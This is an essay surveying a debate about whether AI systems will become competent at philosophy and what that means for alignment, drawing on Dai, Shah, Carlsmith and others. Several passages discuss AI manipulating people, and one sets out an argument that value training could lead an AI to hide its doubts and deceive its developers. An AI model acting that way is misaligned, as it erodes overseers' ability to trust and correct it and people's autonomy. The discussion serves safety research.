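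One commenter on the post asked why, if philosophy is just another science, people understand its nature so much less well. Mathematics has set theory and formal logic, and science has Solomonoff induction, a mathematical rule for making predictions that favours simpler explanations of the data. These are far from perfect, but philosophy has nothing like them. This is a fair challenge to Williamson, though scientists made a great deal of progress before anybody had such a rule, so philosophers may not need one either. Another commenter thought philosophy differs from other fields in how easily people get stuck in wrong answers, because contradictions are harder to spot than in mathematics and "reality doesn't push back".

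For training AI, this second difference matters more than whether philosophy counts as a science. Mathematicians do without experiments, but they have proofs, which a computer can check. Williamson expects progress from combining the two kinds of system. He told Liu and colleagues that an AI that could both discuss philosophical issues and produce proofs and mathematical models might already work at the level of a really good philosopher, and that this need not be far away. Such a system could check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but people would still need some way to tell whether the premises were true.

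## The reply that philosophical skill comes with general capability

Shah's optimism came mainly from how he expected AI to develop, not from how much philosophy there was for it to read. In his 2019 exchange with Dai, he predicted that if powerful AI arrived fairly soon, it would have developed in much the way humans did. His examples were OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which had learned to play complex video games, and the early language model GPT-2. He expected AI that grew out of such work to have roughly the human mix of strengths and weaknesses, so his first guess was that it would help philosophy and technology about equally.

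### Would AI widen the gap?

Shah thought people are good at technology and bad at philosophy, and he expected the same of AI. That gap already exists, so to show that AI makes things worse, Dai had to show that the gap would grow faster with AI than without it. Shah suspected he had earlier confused these two claims, which would explain why he had once agreed with Dai.

Suppose that every decade people take ten steps forward in technology and one in philosophy. If AI makes both five times faster, they take fifty steps in technology and five in philosophy. The difference per decade grows from nine steps to forty-five, but people still reach each new technology with as much philosophy as they would have had without AI. Equal acceleration is therefore harmless if people need only philosophy to handle new technology, but more worrying if they also need time, for example to change their laws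 and habits.

Shah thought the gap might even narrow. He reasoned that animals have some ability with technology but none with philosophy, and that humans are "just barely" capable of philosophical progress, so AI may have more room to improve on humans in philosophy than in technology. He called these intuitions extremely fragile and probably wrong.

Another commenter suggested that AI research might make philosophical problems easier, and gave two examples. Robert Axelrod's tournaments between game-playing programs had taught people about cooperation, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett had used a simple computer simulation, Conway's Game of Life, to think about free will. A second commenter replied that such examples only make existing ideas clearer to more people and leave the fundamental problems unsolved.

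Dai doubted that AI would be even as good at philosophy, relative to its technical skill, as humans are. Customers pay more for technical skill, so developers may spend more on improving it and neglect philosophy, just as the wider economy does. He admitted that this was a reason for general pessimism rather than for preferring one of his five routes to another, and Shah agreed. The argument still weakens Shah's prediction, because an AI's abilities depend on what its developers choose to train as well as on how they train it.

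### An ability nobody can explain

Dai accepted that Shah might be right, since humans became able to do philosophy for some reason that nobody understands, and AI might too for the same reason. But he thought it risky to count on this. People would have no plan if human-level AI arrived without the ability, and even if AI seemed to help, they could not tell real help from error. Shah agreed that this was a strong argument for Dai's position.

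Bentham's Bulldog finds the same fact encouraging. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and solving Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted your choice, didn't help with either. Evolution still produced a general ability to reason, which also let people do philosophy. The same could happen with superintelligence, and developers can also aim for philosophical skill directly, which evolution didn't do.

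Bentham's Bulldog is unsure whether philosophical skill comes with general capability. Careful reasoning might only make an AI's beliefs consistent with one another, so an AI with the wrong starting points would stay wrong. Answering some questions might also require consciousness, since a system that has never felt pain may not see why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog replies that AIs learn many human intuitions from human writing, and that people could build conscious AIs to do moral philosophy if they had to.

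The human case shows that general intelligence can bring philosophical ability with it, but not how often it does, because humans are a single example and only a species with that ability would ask where it came from. Bentham's Bulldog's more modest claim, that even AIs that miss the right answers will probably come closer to them than humans do, is easier to accept. But by the same account, an AI that only matched an extremely sharp human philosopher would probably still lose most of the value the future could have had.

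### The example of badly drawn hands

Dai's *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) uses image generators as an example of how much an AI's abilities can differ from a human's. It describes programs that produced impressive landscapes but gave people six fingers or two thumbs. A human artist who could paint such landscapes would at least get the number of fingers right.

He had seen several explanations, including that hands fill only a small part of most training pictures, often at low resolution, and that other objects often hide part of them. Philosophy has similar problems. Good examples are scarce, much of what people label "philosophy" is unhelpful, and philosophy as a whole is a small share of the training data. But developers could always expect to fix the hands, because anyone can spot a sixth finger, people understand anatomy, and a photographer can take more pictures,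 and none of these advantages helps with philosophy.

Dai later added that AI-generated hands had become much better. The leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, still could not count the fingers in a picture. Shown eight fingers, three models answered ten and a fourth answered twelve. Newer models have replaced all four, so the result is weak evidence about AI today, but it does show that AI can be good at making something without being good at judging it.

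One commenter suspected that the landscapes were just as bad as the hands, and that people didn't notice because they are more sensitive to oddities in hands and faces. Another disagreed, saying that faces are easy for the programs because they are uniform and people are forgiving about how realistic they look, whereas almost everything about a hand can vary. If the first commenter was even partly right, the comparison is more worrying than Dai intended, because a philosophical mistake is more like a tree that could not grow that way, which few viewers would notice, than like a sixth finger.

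Another reader asked why developers would not solve the problem by default, by training AI on existing philosophy and having people grade its answers. The reader argued that people would easily notice if an AI was bad at philosophy and would not hand power to it, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. If the difficulty was telling good philosophy from philosophy that only looked good, the reader added, economic policy posed the same difficulty, and researchers should work on the general problem.

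Dai replied that people can probably recover from a bad economic policy. He was more worried that they would use new technology to make their present values permanent, perhaps to show loyalty to a religion or ideology, or that AIs would persuade them with bad arguments. He was unsure about many of the reader's other questions, and he thought this uncertainty left a lot of room for risk. The comparison with mathematics is also weaker than it looks, because employers can identify a bad mathematician by checking the proofs.

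### Ability and disposition

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, makes the most detailed case for expecting AIs to gain philosophical ability by default. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026) describes philosophy as a way of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. Philosophers compare their intuitions about particular cases with general principles and revise both until they fit together, a process called reflective equilibrium. He argues that AIs will need something like this because they will constantly face distributional shift, including decisions no human has had to make.

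Carlsmith calls the target "human-like" philosophy rather than correct philosophy because some questions may have no objectively correct answer. For example, there may be several reasonable ways to extend people's moral views to the use of pigs in medical experiments. People may want an AI to extend those views the way they would, even if they cannot describe how they do it. Teaching an AI this kind of philosophy may therefore be more like raising it in a culture than teaching it mathematics.

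He says an AI must be capable of the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, and must also be disposed to do that kind rather than another. He expects the capability to arrive eventually, because a superintelligence that is better than humans at everything will be better at this too. It would know how people would extend their ethics to a new case, but it might not be disposed to act on that knowledge.

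That argument is sound for an AI that is better than people at everything. Dai worries about an AI that is better than people at most things but not at philosophy, and the argument does not cover that case. Carlsmith himself says the timing could matter a lot, because people will want help from AIs that are not yet superintelligent, and these may need special training.

Carlsmith thinks the main problem is disposition. He sees it as mostly one case of the wider problem of getting good work out of AI when neither experiments nor formal proofs can easily check the result. But he thinks philosophy might be harder than other work of this kind for two reasons. First, if there is no single right way to do philosophy, an AI is less likely to learn to do it well while learning other things. Second, philosophy lacks the feedback that forecasting has. Developers can grade an AI's short-range predictions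 to help test its long-range ones, but ethics has no such results to check against.

Carlsmith would collect excellent examples of human philosophy to train AIs on, especially examples of people applying a principle to a new situation they actually face. He would also train related skills, such as logic, legal reasoning, forecasting and sensitivity to language. The best human judges would grade the AI's reasoning, using scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people judge work they could not judge unaided. Researchers would watch what happens when AIs reflect on their own principles in a contained setting, and would use tools that reveal how an AI reached its answer. AI would help with all of this work.

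One reader warned against making reflective equilibrium part of the definition of human-like philosophy, because philosophers dispute that method too. Carlsmith had said only that philosophers typically work this way, but the warning also applies to his training examples, because whoever chooses them will also be choosing a method.

### The next few steps, and manipulation

Carlsmith agrees with Dai that a good future probably depends on the right answers to questions about consciousness, ethics and decision theory. But he thinks people need to "take the next few steps well", as they have always needed to, and don't yet have to answer those questions or even know what procedure would answer them.

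He gives several reasons why those steps may not require much philosophy. An AI does not need a sophisticated theory to recognise that killing everyone or lying about its motives is unacceptable. If it is unsure about something less obvious, it can often ask. People also get philosophical questions wrong all the time and carry on, and a mistake becomes catastrophic only if it sends them permanently down the wrong path. So people should first build AIs that do not turn against them, then use those AIs to work out how to handle questions that need a more exact match with human thinking.

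This is close to Shah's reply that people can settle philosophy later, but Carlsmith makes an important exception for manipulation. People would consider it a catastrophe if AIs systematically manipulated them, yet nobody has a good account of where manipulation begins. Brainwashing clearly counts, but it is unclear whether emotional rhetoric does. A highly capable AI will predict and control people's reactions far better than any parent, teacher or advertiser, so even one that tries to avoid manipulating people will constantly face cases for which human practice offers no guidance.

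The AI will often be unable to ask, since the case may be too complicated for a person to understand or there may be no time. Asking may also raise the question at issue. If the AI can predict that one wording will get the answer yes and another the answer no, it determines the answer by choosing the wording. Dai had raised with Shah the similar problem of questions that corrupt the person who has to answer them.

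The problem of manipulation cannot wait, because people will be talking to advanced AIs while they do the research that is supposed to solve the other problems. Carlsmith says that if avoiding manipulation requires an extremely human-like concept of it, and a human-like way of extending that concept, any remaining difference from human thinking is a serious problem. This exception weakens much of his argument about the next few steps, since nearly all of those steps involve taking an AI's advice. One reader called a world that faces this problem "absurdly dangerous" and asked whether Carlsmith would really prefer a pause in AI development but thought it impossible.

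### Dai's objections

Dai welcomed the attention to the subject but thought that Carlsmith had understated the difficulties. He raised five related objections in a comment on the essay:

- Human feedback on philosophy is slow and expensive, and nothing trustworthy lies beneath it. If AIs end up better than people at most things but worse or distorted in philosophy, it may be too late to stop.
- Human judgements are not safe as a target for a superhuman optimizer, which may find answers that people approve of for the wrong reasons.
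- Scalable oversight has been underwhelming so far, at least in public reports, and philosophy is an especially hard case for it.
- AIs may fail to learn some important part of human philosophy in time, even if they seem competent on the surface.
- Philosophers disagree so much that many of them must be wrong. Developers would have to impose their own tradition on everyone else or somehow reproduce all the traditions, and Dai finds neither acceptable.

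The last objection already arises in practice. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* observed that ChatGPT seems to favour analytic philosophy, the tradition dominant in English-speaking universities, and that the commenter's friends in the rival continental tradition dislike this. Carlsmith acknowledges that people differ in how they would reflect on their values, but he treats this as part of the general question of whose values an AI should follow and takes no strong position on that question.

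Training an AI to have the right disposition could also damage its philosophical ability. Dai argues in *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* (2025) that an AI trained to share human values may learn to suppress any reasoning that casts doubt on them. It might say it is uncertain about ethics in general but never apply that uncertainty to its own values. Or it might realise that its certainty is unjustified and hide this from its developers, in which case they would have trained it to deceive them.

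Dai later saw one narrow way out of the situation in his first objection. AIs that were bad at philosophy might recognise this weakness, understand what it meant for humanity's strategy, and help bring about a pause. He expected AIs to lack this strategic competence by default too, but thought it might be somewhat easier to give them than philosophical competence. An AI can recognise that it has not solved a problem without being able to solve it, though it needs to know what a solution would look like.

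Dai has remained pessimistic overall. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, he called it "enormously risky" to go through the transition to advanced AI, even with help from corrigible AIs, without either solving metaphilosophy or making AIs able to reach correct philosophical conclusions by themselves. He knew of only one professional philosopher working directly on alignment, and compared the situation to building a particle collider with engineers but no physicists. In a 2026 interview, he and Forethought discussed whether the wisdom of leading AIs must lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science, and whether well-designed institutions could produce a good future even if people never agree on philosophy.

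Dai wants a pause in AI development. Someone objected that a pause might do ten times as much good once AI was capable enough to help with the problems. Dai asked why there could be only one pause. He argued that an early one could set a precedent and lead to better AIs, and that later pauses would be much easier if the first lasted until people could build aligned AIs competent in philosophy and strategy.

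Some of the more hopeful philosophers still expect the skill to take effort. Clay and Ontiveros argue in the journal *Metaphilosophy* that AI could affect philosophy as much as the invention of writing did, and that it will probably speed up philosophical progress significantly. But they also argue that philosophers have an obligation to help develop the AI tools.

### What AI can do now

AI systems now prove major mathematical theorems, including some that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This is strong evidence that AI can reason abstractly at a very high level, and it counts against the view that philosophy is out of AI's reach because it requires long chains of difficult thought. But computers can check proofs, so developers can reward a system for producing correct arguments, not just convincing ones.

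Bentham's Bulldog favours a plan by Carl Shulman in which people find out which AI reasons best in checkable fields and then ask it about philosophy. The plan's central uncertainty is whether success in those fields carries over to philosophy. A reader on Forethought's site argued that people should not simply extrapolate if the fields differ in important ways. Bentham's Bulldog agreed that the AIs should probably also have to correctly answer philosophical questions on which people are already confident. The reader replied that this was better but not enough, because people should also ask whether the AIs' methods are plausible in themselves, and they need some view of philosophical method to decide which answers are right. Needing such a view brings back Dai's problem, although testing AIs against fairly uncontroversial answers would at least expose one that was badly wrong.

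The people in this debate have mostly offered impressions of how well AI already does philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog places current models below doctoral students and professional philosophers but above most undergraduates. Williamson rates them slightly higher, comparing them to a moderately competent professional. Both assessments concern how well the models argue today, and neither shows whether a model would notice that a whole approach was mistaken.

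Bentham's Bulldog wants developers to design proper tests of philosophical skill. Such tests would be hard to build because experts disagree on the most important questions, and a high score might only mean that a model shared the graders' tradition. It would be easier to test whether models can find the flaw in an argument that philosophers of every school reject, but graders could still recognise only mistakes they understood themselves. Speakers on a Forethought podcast discussed whether anyone could tell that an AI had become superhuman at philosophy, and how people who reject moral conclusions for seeming weird might lock in something mediocre.
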